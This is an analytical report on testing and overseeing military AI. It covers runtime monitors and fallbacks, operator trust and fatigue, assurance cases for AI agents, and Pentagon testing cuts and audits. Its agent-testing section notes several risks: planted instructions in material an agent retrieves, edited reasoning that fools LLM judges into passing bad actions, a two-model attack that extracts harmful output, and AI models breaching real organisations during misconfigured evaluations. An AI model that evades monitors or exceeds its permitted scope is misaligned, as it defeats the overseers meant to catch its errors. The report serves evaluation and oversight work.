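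The system has to switch to the simpler backup controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose an AI model steers the drone towards a hill at 30 metres a second, and the backup controller needs 200 metres to climb over it. If the monitor checks once a second and the handover takes another second, the drone may travel 60 metres before it starts to climb. So the monitor must be set to trigger the switch at least 260 metres from the hill. Testers can check each of these numbers separately, without having to predict everything the AI model might do.

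Detection is harder to protect in this way. A monitor can calculate the distance to a hill from a map and the drone's position, but no simple calculation shows whether an unmarked road is really empty. The base would have to rely on indirect triggers and on modes that depend less on the detector:

| Trigger | Mode |
|---|---|
| Visibility above 8 kilometres and no alarm from the gate log | The detector watches the road and the guards respond to its alarms |
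| Visibility of 4 to 8 kilometres, or four misses among the last 27 vehicles | The radar runs as well, and a guard watches the video |
| Visibility below 4 kilometres, or no picture | A patrol waits five kilometres down the road |

Testers should try each fallback in the conditions that trigger it. A radar trial on clear days, for instance, would not show whether the guards can start the radar on a dark and hazy night. Testers should also test the return to normal operation. If the system switches modes at 8 kilometres of visibility both when haze thickens and when it clears, small changes around that threshold could change the mode every few minutes. To prevent this, the base could require visibility to stay above 9 kilometres for an hour before going back to the detector alone.

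*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, names runtime monitoring as one of the features that let software-based systems lose capability gradually instead of failing outright. Many of the underlying methods come from cars, factories and energy networks, and the researchers ask what engineers must add to make these methods trustworthy against an adversary. The researchers do not expect to validate a full cycle of updates with operators under realistic conditions until 2029 or 2030.

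### When the monitor fails too

An obvious objection is that a monitor may fail in the same conditions as the model. On hazy nights the base's detector misses 40 per cent of trucks. Suppose a second AI model looks at the same video and, in laboratory tests, flags 90 per cent of the detector's failures. If that rate held in haze, the share of trucks passing with neither a detection nor a warning would be

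0.40 × 0.10 = 4 per cent.

If the haze also blinds the monitor, so that it flags only 30 per cent of failures, the share is

0.40 × 0.70 = 28 per cent.

The objection is sound for any monitor that depends on the same camera and similar training data as the detector. Testers therefore need the monitor's success rate in the conditions where the detector does badly, not just an average over all conditions. Under FAIREST, degradation detection is a separate requirement, so a programme could set a separate pass mark for it.

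A monitor that works on a different principle is less likely to fail along with the detector. A visibility meter beside the road measures haze without looking for trucks, though it can't detect a scratched lens. The gate log can reveal a scratched lens, but this may take two weeks. The patrol's truck is the most direct check, because if the detector fails to mark a vehicle that the guards know is there, they can tell something is wrong without another model.

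An opponent can also exploit sensitive monitors. If the base closes its road whenever the view is poor, he can force it to close with a few smoke grenades. The commander therefore has to count unnecessary fallbacks against the system, and testers should try to provoke them.

### The operator as part of the recovery

Most of these fallbacks depend on a guard who notices a warning, believes it and acts in time. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a record of a session at an international meeting in Seoul, notes that many systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't effectively check whether the person will do so. Testers also often leave out cases in which a person overrules a correct machine.

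A short formula includes both effects. Let a be the accuracy of the model, c the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the operator wrongly changes. Then

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × c − a × w.

If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, but its operators correct only 10 per cent of its errors and spoil 2 per cent of its correct answers, the team is right 93.6 per cent of the time. If another model is right 90 per cent of the time, but its clearer display helps operators correct 60 per cent of its errors and spoil only 1 per cent of its correct answers, that team is right 95.1 per cent of the time. Helmer and colleagues make the same comparison without numbers, and say that no one has yet found a reliable way to capture it in testing.

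Most programmes can get only tens of participants for a test. If 15 of 30 guards notice a failing detector, the true share who would notice could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Simulated operators would allow more trials, but the people at the session did not consider any existing simulation of this kind validated.

Experiments give some reason to worry that people will keep trusting a system after seeing it fail. Robinette and colleagues (2016), whose work INCOSE cites, staged an emergency with smoke and fire alarms and offered people a robot guide. All 26 participants followed it, although it had just guided half of them badly. The sample was small, and following a robot through a smoky corridor differs from reading marks on a screen.

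A steadily reliable system can also make people less watchful. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues reported two experiments in which 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Among people doing several tasks, those whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at spotting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. People who only had to watch the automation detected failures well under both conditions. The base's guards also answer the radio and open the gate, so a detector that has worked well for months may fail when they are least likely to notice.

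Fatigue may matter as much as trust. In INCOSE's magazine, Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University report a simulation of 21 ways for a person and an AI model to divide the work of crossing a minefield. They combined seven ways of deciding whether a stretch of road held a mine with three ways of choosing the route. Scanning a road took one minute, driving along it took 20 minutes or more, and clearing a mine took an hour. They ran the simulation 5,000 times for each environment.

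The simulated people became less accurate as they tired. With each decision, the lower end of their accuracy range fell by 0.3 percentage points and the upper end by 0.2, until the decline stopped after 70 decisions. On rocky ground, this lowers the middle of the range from 77.5 per cent to 60. As the maps grew from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 points, the number of mines hit rose most steeply when a person made every decision or approved the model's, and was steadier when the model decided alone.

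Results varied least between types of terrain when a person decided alone, or decided first and consulted the model when unsure. They varied most when the model decided first and a person approved its answers or stepped in when its confidence was low. This is a common way to add human oversight, and it did badly here even though Singh and Szajnfarber assumed that the model's confidence always matched its accuracy. Real models are often overconfident in new conditions, so a person waiting for a low confidence score might step in even less often.

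These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about accuracy and fatigue, which they did not measure on people. One way of dividing the work by terrain gave swamps and woods to the model, although a rested person was slightly more accurate there on average. After 10 decisions in a swamp, or 20 in a wood, the simulated person had tired enough to lose that advantage. If accuracy declined more slowly, the best division might be different. The simulation also assumed that a person was always free to help, which is unlikely at a small base with one guard awake.

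A live test can replace some of these assumptions. With the commander's agreement, testers could hide the detector's marks for some of the patrol's trucks during ordinary shifts, while a safety observer watches the road. They would record how long the guards take to notice, whether they switch to the radar, and how many vehicles pass in the meantime. Guards who expect the trial will probably watch more closely than usual, so testers should run it without warning, both early and late in a shift.

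The test should continue after the marks return, because guards who have seen the detector fail may ignore it once it works again. If they do, the base has not recovered even though the model has. When Saliba presented the results of the minefield competition in September 2025, measuring how trust falls and recovers was still listed as future work.

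## Assurance cases and the testing of AI agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with tools such as databases, maps and messaging software. The base's detector performs one task on each image, whereas an agent that plans the base's patrols might look up the weather, query the gate log, hand part of the problem to a second agent and then write a schedule, without anyone having specified those steps in advance.

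The Pentagon promised rigorous testing of Agent Network throughout its development and fielding. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence current test methods can justify in such systems. They found that the weak point is the reasoning from test results to a conclusion about the system in the field. An assurance case requires developers to write that reasoning down.

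### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. The April 2025 framework by Kapusta and colleagues applies the method to the Pentagon's AI systems. Its top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. No single test could show this, so developers divide the claim into smaller ones that tests can support.

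The work has three phases. In the first, developers describe the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They also write the claims and decide what kinds of evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will decide whether to accept it. In the second, they test the system, fix the problems they find and check the fixes, repeating this until stakeholders accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in service, operators monitor performance, control versions, and reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever a new risk appears.

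Deciding beforehand what evidence is needed makes it harder for a developer to pick only the favourable results. The framework also lets a programme reuse its existing safety, cybersecurity and test reports, so separate offices don't each demand their own version of the same trial. But like Manual 5000.101, it sets no minimum performance. It also assigns no roles and leaves the choice of test methods to the developer. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail to put the process into practice.

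A small assurance case for the base's detector shows how the parts of such a case fit together. Its evidence comes from the night rows of the earlier test matrix.

| Part | The detector on hazy nights |
|---|---|
| Claim | With visibility between 4 and 8 kilometres at night, the detector raises an alarm in time for at least 80 per cent of vehicles |
| Evidence | It missed 3 of 28 vehicles in live trials |
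| Argument | A detector that found only 80 per cent would do this well just 16 per cent of the time, and the trials resembled the nights that the claim covers |
| Doubt | The weather log shows that visibility never fell below 6 kilometres during the trials |

The doubt defeats the second half of the argument, so the trials no longer support the claim for thicker haze. The detector still found 25 of 28 vehicles, and the claim may still be true. Engineers call such a doubt an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater would count against the claim itself, such as a gate log showing that half the trucks on such nights had arrived without an alarm.

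The base can fly more trials in thicker haze, or it can narrow the claim to visibility of 6 kilometres or more and post a patrol when visibility is lower. The narrower claim needs no new flights, but it makes measuring the visibility every night more important.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues looked for doubts of this kind across military testing. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO defence bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document showed what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. The practices cover eight subjects, from basic performance and robustness to security and work with human operators, and three stages: component tests, tests of the complete system, and monitoring in service. The researchers also used about a dozen interviews with specialists,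 whom they chose through personal contacts, to help qualify the findings.

They then identified what each method assumes about the system under test, keeping an assumption only if the method's description stated or directly implied it. They grouped the resulting eight assumptions into four categories and compared them with seven properties of agents, such as memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to delegate work.

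| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test an example of each | It puts together new sequences of actions while it works |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs when they design the test | It decides which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected platforms and tools is fixed | New tools and agents can join after certification |
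| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour under the same version number |
| Stability | The objective stays the same during the task | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's free text becomes another agent's input |
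| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It works fast, delegates, and changes in ways the operator can't see |

One of the review's command scenarios illustrates the first assumption. An agent managing the forces in a theatre proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the main force exposed. Testers who sort behaviour by type would class both as unit reassignments and might test only the first. A mission-based risk analysis would separate them, but only if the analysts had thought of the second move, and the agent can generate far more combinations than they can list.

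In a second scenario, an agent keeps the common picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. When one watch hands over to the next, the new officer inherits a picture that doesn't distinguish the agent's inferences from its observations. On Monday the agent might infer from a vessel's low speed that it is probably a trawler, and by Wednesday the picture might show a trawler without the "probably". The stored inference affects what the agent does next, although it did not exist when testers examined the system. The software hasn't changed, so no rule requires a new test. Testers could freeze the memory to keep their evidence valid, but the agent would then lose the continuity that made it useful.

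The third scenario concerns composability. A planning agent assigns supply, strike and reconnaissance planning to three other agents and merges their plans. Each plan is sound by itself, but the supply plan may have the tankers in one place on Tuesday while the strike plan needs them somewhere else on Monday. Testers who examine the three agents separately will miss such conflicts. Staff officers used to catch them by talking to one another, but the merged process removes those conversations.

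Agents also complicate designed experiments because they can change which inputs they use. Suppose testers compare clear weather with fog, and the agent switches from cameras to radar in fog. A drop in performance could then come from the weather or from the change of sensor. The comparison still shows how well the agent performs in fog, which may be all the commander needs, but it doesn't show engineers what to fix. An opponent may also plant instructions in the material an agent retrieves, and checking the material's format won't reveal them.

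The boundary around an agent can fail even during a test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Changes in an agent's objective are even harder to judge. If an agent makes a flank its top priority, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. The output looks the same in both cases.

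### Errors over a long task

A planning task may take an agent dozens of steps. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody corrects any of them, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ, the same expression as in the zero-failure formula. At 99 per cent per step, that gives

0.99⁵⁰ = 61 per cent over 50 steps, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 per cent over 100.

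To finish 95 per cent of 100-step tasks without an error, the agent could make only one error in about 1,950 steps.

Neither condition holds exactly. Errors tend to cluster, because a wrong grid reference at step 3 can cause errors in every later step that depends on it, and because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent gets every step right in the easier half of its tasks and 98 per cent of steps right in the harder half. Its average per-step accuracy is still 99 per cent, but it completes 68 per cent of 50-step tasks without an error instead of 61 per cent. In the harder half, it completes 36 per cent without an error.

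Agents also correct some of their mistakes. If the agent corrects half of its errors, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 per cent. But it can't take back a message that another unit has already acted on. Its error rate may also grow as the task goes on and it has a longer record to track. If the error rate doubled to 2 per cent after step 50, the agent would complete 22 per cent of 100-step tasks.

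The simple formula can therefore be wrong in either direction, and testers can't replace long trials with a per-step score from short ones. They need to run whole tasks at the length a staff would use. They also need to read the record of the agent's steps, because an agent can reach an acceptable plan after taking an unsafe action.

### Variation between runs

The same agent can also produce different plans from the same starting point. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2025), Atil and colleagues ran five language models on eight common tasks, ten times each, with settings that should have made the output repeatable. Accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs. The tasks were general question answering, not military, and the models gave single answers. In an agent, a small early difference can lead it to use a different source, reach a different intermediate result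 and finally produce a different plan.

Average success rates can hide how consistently an agent performs. Suppose two agents each solve 80 per cent of their attempts at ten planning problems. The first solves eight of the problems every time and never solves the other two. The second has an 80 per cent chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Over five attempts, the first solves eight problems without a failure, while the second does so for only about three, since 0.8⁵ is about 33 per cent. A commander can learn to keep the first agent away from the two problems it can't solve, but can't do the same with the second, which may fail on any of the ten.

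Run-to-run variation also makes it hard to tell whether an update has helped. If the old version succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the new one 85 per cent, the difference is 5 percentage points, but with 20 runs of each version its standard error is 12 points. Testers would need about 460 runs of each version for the difference to be twice its standard error. Research on groups of agents has the same problem. Richard and colleagues cite Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), who found that the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

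The remedy is to repeat the same task with the model, settings, tools and starting memory held fixed, and to treat later behaviour as changed only if it falls outside the range those runs produced. Wiping the memory before each run brings the trials closer to independent, but the agent then lacks the memory it would have after a staff had used it for three months. Testers could avoid both problems by copying the memory of an agent in service and starting every run from the copy, though the copy would become outdated as the agent's memory grew.

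### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which compared people and software on command tasks. In the second experiment, six companies and an Air Force team supplied software that recommended which aircraft, weapons or other means to use against a target. Battle managers worked through scenarios with and without it. By the Air Force's account, the software made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it. Two of the companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

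The third experiment also involved British and Canadian personnel. People took about 19 minutes to produce a solution. Forty-eight per cent of their solutions counted as viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best software.

The gain in speed is too large to be an accident of the test. The comparison of quality is less reliable because it compares the best of several programs with people in general. Luck probably raised the winning program's score, as it does for the developer who picks the best of 20 detectors. The Air Force's announcements also leave out the number of solutions scored and the scoring rules, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

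The number of solutions is a further difficulty, because more than 6,000 for 20 problems is about 300 each. If 97 per cent of those were viable, an officer in a hurry would still have to avoid the nine that were not. An option that depends on the wrong sensor for the weather could look as convincing as one that would work. The experiments also tested only one stage of planning at a time, so they provide little evidence about an agent that works through 100 steps or keeps its memory for weeks.

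### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues concluded that the public record doesn't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command". They proposed ten narrower claims for the first three groups of assumptions and looked for methods that could supply evidence for each claim. Some of the methods came from aviation, nuclear power, medicine, finance and automated driving, where regulators also deal with systems that change in service.

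| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a limited role in stated conditions | Scenarios sampled from those conditions, as in tests of automated cars | A battlefield is harder to specify than a road, and has an opponent |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Step-by-step review of the agent's record | People need a long time to label the steps |
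| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Rules that block a forbidden use of a tool | A mission goal in ordinary language is too vague to become a rule |
| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Repeated runs and monitoring of behaviour | A stable average can hide instability on particular tasks |
| They can trace a change to its cause | Logs, replays, and trials with altered memory | A replay covers only what the system recorded |
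| Corrections reach every part of the system in time | Tests of deletion and of return to an earlier state | Agents may act on old copies first |
| Confidence in the parts also holds for the assembled system | Trials that vary how the agents are connected | Each trial covers only its own scenario |
| Testers can observe and describe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | The messages have no fixed specification |
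| They can trace a failure to the agent that began it | Faults inserted where one agent hands work to another | Content can be well formed and still wrong |
| They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Long-term monitoring of how the agents work together | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

Under the third claim, for example, a programme might let an agent draft any order but have separate software refuse to send one without an officer's authorisation. As with the F-16's ground-collision system, testers don't have to predict everything the AI might do, but somebody must be able to define the dangerous action exactly. "Do not send an order without authorisation" is precise enough, whereas "Do not weaken the main attack" is too vague.

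For the second claim, testers may want to have another language model review the record, because people can't read thousands of steps. Richard and colleagues consider such judges useful for exploring problems but not for certification. In one study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An opponent who could influence what the agent writes might therefore get bad actions past review.

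The seventh claim matters because components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), an attacker obtained harmful output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination, so the 43 per cent figure doesn't predict the rate for a command system. The experiment does show that approving each model separately is no substitute for testing the assembled system by attacking it.

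Testers can gather some of this evidence only after fielding. One suggestion is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified, replay some live inputs through it from time to time, and measure how far the fielded agent has diverged from it. Where there is no evidence, Richard and colleagues want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and a condition under which the approval expires. For the base's patrol planner, approval might lapse after 60 days or as soon as anyone connects a new tool.

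The review has substantial limits. It uses public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps, and test teams may have informal methods that no document describes. The researchers ran no experiments. They inferred that the methods don't fit agents by comparing descriptions of the methods with the properties of agents. Many of the remedies come from recent preprints and are untried in a command post. The findings therefore show where the published evidence is thin, but cannot show that any particular system is unsafe.

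They also left supervision out of the ten claims, except for the channel through which people give an agent its instructions. Testing whether an officer can supervise an agent requires experiments with people, which were outside the 240 practices, and a stable measure of the agent's performance for judging the officer's trust.

### The evaluation system that the Pentagon sought

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for tools that could fill part of the gap. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reported the request, called MYSTIC DEPOT. In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* had argued that the Pentagon lacked standardised,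 enforceable benchmarks for AI safety, and proposed a benchmarking hub led by the Pentagon's AI office and the Defense Innovation Unit.

The government wanted an evaluation harness and a method for writing benchmarks. An evaluation harness is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, records what it does and scores the results. It had to accept any company's system and run on unclassified networks, classified networks, and computers with no outside connection. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, suppliers had to identify the abilities that matter for a mission, divide them into measurable tasks, set fair baselines with open models, and make the benchmarks hard to game. The government also wanted to test new models as companies released them, which suits the Pentagon's target of fielding them within 30 days.

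To test agents under degraded conditions, the harness had to simulate operational stress and failing networks in a controlled and repeatable way. Repeatability lets testers impose the same interruptions on every system. For instance, they could delay the same reports by 40 seconds and drop the same third of the messages for two competing agents. In a live exercise, one agent might do better only because it had better radio conditions.

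The harness also had to let testers compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, using measures of workload, usability and mission performance. The aim, according to the announcement quoted by Defense News correspondent Peck, was to find out whether teams achieve better outcomes than people or AI alone. The public figures for Maven don't include this comparison. The comparison is most useful when testers make it separately for each condition, as these invented success rates show.

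| | Good network | Degraded network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Agent alone | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Officers with the agent | 85% | 55% | 70% |

On average, officers do best with the agent. But when the network is degraded, they do worse with it than without it, perhaps because they spend time on plans built from old reports. If they use the agent only while the network is good, the average rises to 75 per cent.

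MYSTIC DEPOT would address several of the problems described in the review, particularly variation between runs and testing AI without its users. A library of standard tasks is less suited to an agent whose memory has grown for months, unless testers load that memory first. Companies had until 24 March to respond. Public reporting appears to end there, with no winner announced, so it is unclear whether anyone has built the system.

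### Whether narrow claims are enough

Commanders decide whether to use a system for one job, under certain conditions, with particular safeguards, so they seldom need a claim broader than that. The base had to show only where visibility was good enough for its detector and where a patrol would take over, not that the detector was reliable everywhere. Narrow claims are also easier to refute, which gives a reviewer a fair chance of finding any error. If an agent only suggests patrol times and a sergeant can ignore them, a limited role, a block on sending orders and a known range of variation may be all the assurance the base needs.

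Critics can reply that a list of narrow claims doesn't show that the whole system is safe. Suppose reviewers think each of the ten claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent, and it could be as low as 50 per cent if they aren't. Even ten true claims would not cover a failure that nobody had listed. The failures that worry commanders most, such as sound plans that conflict or an opponent who feeds the agent false reports, involve the whole system. The claims about groups of agents cover these failures, but the methods for testing those claims are among the least developed.

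The more serious objection is that even the claims that are easiest to prove leave a risk that the review did not assess. Testers can show convincingly that an agent cannot send an order until an officer approves it, but the officer may still approve a bad order. If an agent proposes 60 reallocations in an hour, the officer has a minute for each, and a high approval rate could mean that the plans are good or that nobody is reading them. Richard and colleagues suggest recording when officers reject a recommendation and why. Testers could go further in an exercise by planting flawed plans among the agent's proposals, such as the one that moves the screening unit an hour before the attack, and counting how many the officers stop.

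## Faster fielding and the dispute over how much testing is enough

An exercise with planted mistakes needs officers, observers and time. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has cut the staff of its independent test office and set a 30-day target for bringing new AI models into use. Its leaders regard delay as the greater danger, while critics expect troops and civilians to suffer from faults that a test would have found.

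### The cut to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. He wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to field the best systems quickly. He expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year. He also put the office's senior civilian executives on leave, ordered its contractor support ended within seven days, and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy test official, to perform the director's duties.

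A June 2026 review by GAO breaks down the civilian posts by area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Counts of the staff before the cut vary. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, also from GAO's review. In Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), a defence official said at the time that the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The lower numbers may leave out vacant posts. By every count, the order removed more than 60 per cent of the civilian posts, and the office later regained some of them.

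The list of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the staff cut does not explain the whole drop. Based on the table's totals, there were about three programmes for each civilian post before the cut, nearly six just after it, and about four by January 2026. Staff who follow individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. For about two months, they also lost access to test data that IDA manages for the office.

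GAO concluded that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed cases. The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, because faults can't be documented unless someone looks for them, and GAO finished its work 13 months after the cut.

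Many newer programmes were never on the list. By February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the fast acquisition route called the middle tier. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use that route to avoid the operational tests the law requires.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth extended the emphasis on speed to AI in a strategy memo dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. In remarks on the website of Air University, an Air Force college, he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

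The strategy has several parts that affect testing:

- The Pentagon's AI office must arrange for new models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in a statute.
- Seven leading projects, including Agent Network, must report how fast they deploy.
- Figures on use and mission impact will mainly decide which AI projects keep their money.

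The board cannot waive the law that requires initial operational testing of major programmes before full-rate production. Manual 5000.101 is a departmental rule, so under the strategy's wording the board could waive its requirements for separate test data and a monitoring plan. The manual does not cover generative AI, so the board had less to waive for the models that the 30-day target mainly concerns.

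The case for a short deadline is that troops get newer models. Suppose a company releases a new model every 90 days. If testing takes 30 days, the model in use is between 30 and 120 days old. If testing takes 180 days, the company has released two newer models by the time troops receive the tested one.

But 30 days allow few trials with people. If testers could run two full staff exercises on each of 20 working days, 40 successes in a row would show at least 95 per cent reliability with 87 per cent confidence. Showing at least 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence would take 299 successes in a row, or about 150 working days. Automated tests are much faster if testers have prepared the tasks and scoring rules before the model arrives.

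A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, welcomes the removal of many barriers but argues that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June repeated the one-month target and made assurance one of its four pillars, but according to the commentary, the memorandum named no office to do this work and directed no money to it. The commentary also reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the leading projects and has not described their status.

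### AI-supported targeting in the Iran campaign

American forces used AI on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The figures below all appear in the War on the Rocks commentary, but they come from different sources and measure different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | Pentagon data | All strikes in the campaign, with or without AI |
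| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | The commentary's own account | Targets that Central Command generated and ranked using Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System |
| 5,000 in a single day | A claim credited to Project Maven | The speed that targeting has since reached |
| 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour | A goal credited to intelligence officials | An ambition, not a result |

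The time available to check each target depends on the number of reviewers as well as the number of targets. If 20 officers were on duty at all times and did nothing but check targets, an officer could spend 29 minutes on each target at 1,000 targets a day, less than six minutes at 5,000 a day, and 72 seconds at 1,000 an hour. The real number of reviewers is not public.

None of these figures shows how many targets were correct, how many the officers rejected, or how many civilians died because a target was wrong. Maven's published accuracy figures date from 2024, when soldiers were more accurate than the software, and nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has closed. The campaign therefore shows that commanders relied on AI at high speed. It would be a test of accuracy only if the military had compared the recommendations with what was at each location and published the result.

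### What the test office found

In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, Quade writes that testers must keep pace with AI and other new technology. He wants them to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, because hardware and software alone cannot accomplish a mission. He also supports designed experiments, and simulations that testers continually check against physical trials.

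The findings on AI mostly concern what testers lack. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same report, testers need more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. They also need simulated ranges that expose an autonomous system's real hardware and software to realistic conditions. DOT&E plans to study which skills the test workforce lacks after the recent reductions.

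Some of these shortages predate the cut. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) described the previous annual report's finding that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI. Restoring the lost posts would therefore ease the workload but would not by itself give the office the skills it needs.

Some failures are obvious even to non-specialists. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using software from Anduril, an American defence company, had stalled during a Navy exercise off California that May. Sailors had warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and do not point to a fundamental weakness in its technology. A stall in an exercise is better than one in combat, but a buyer would need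 the failure rate from one exercise to the next to judge whether the software was improving.

### The audit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, GAO published its audit of how the Pentagon carries out its Responsible AI guidance. By February the department had reported 378 uses of AI. GAO selected ten, each from a different part of the department, and surveyed an official about each one. The projects included target recognition, surveillance and tools for tactical decisions, according to KJZZ.

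Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that a majority had at least begun to apply the guidance.

Ten answers can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If GAO had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent of the 378 uses. GAO did not select the projects at random, so even that range does not strictly apply.

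The answers are also hard to interpret. A team that has identified risks may have looked harder than one that has not, so six out of ten could be a good sign. An official who does not know about monitoring may work on a project that is years from deployment, or may not be the person who plans it. GAO surveyed the officials about their projects and did not test the AI systems.

The audit's findings about staff and progress are firmer because they are complete counts. Only three of the Responsible AI Division's ten authorised posts were filled in February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI plan were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that was supposed to help different parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until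 August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

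### Three positions

Hegseth argues that slow purchasing leaves troops to fight without tools they could have had. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. His AI strategy applies the same argument to model errors, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also treats operators' use of a system as the main test. Under this plan, operators receive a system early, developers hear from them "within days not years", and updates follow faster than an enemy can adapt.

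Members of Congress who want the cuts reversed argue that no one can replace an independent tester. In a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, they recall that Congress created DOT&E after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. They write that the cuts endanger service members and waste public money, and that by May 2026 the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology rejects the choice between speed and care, arguing that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

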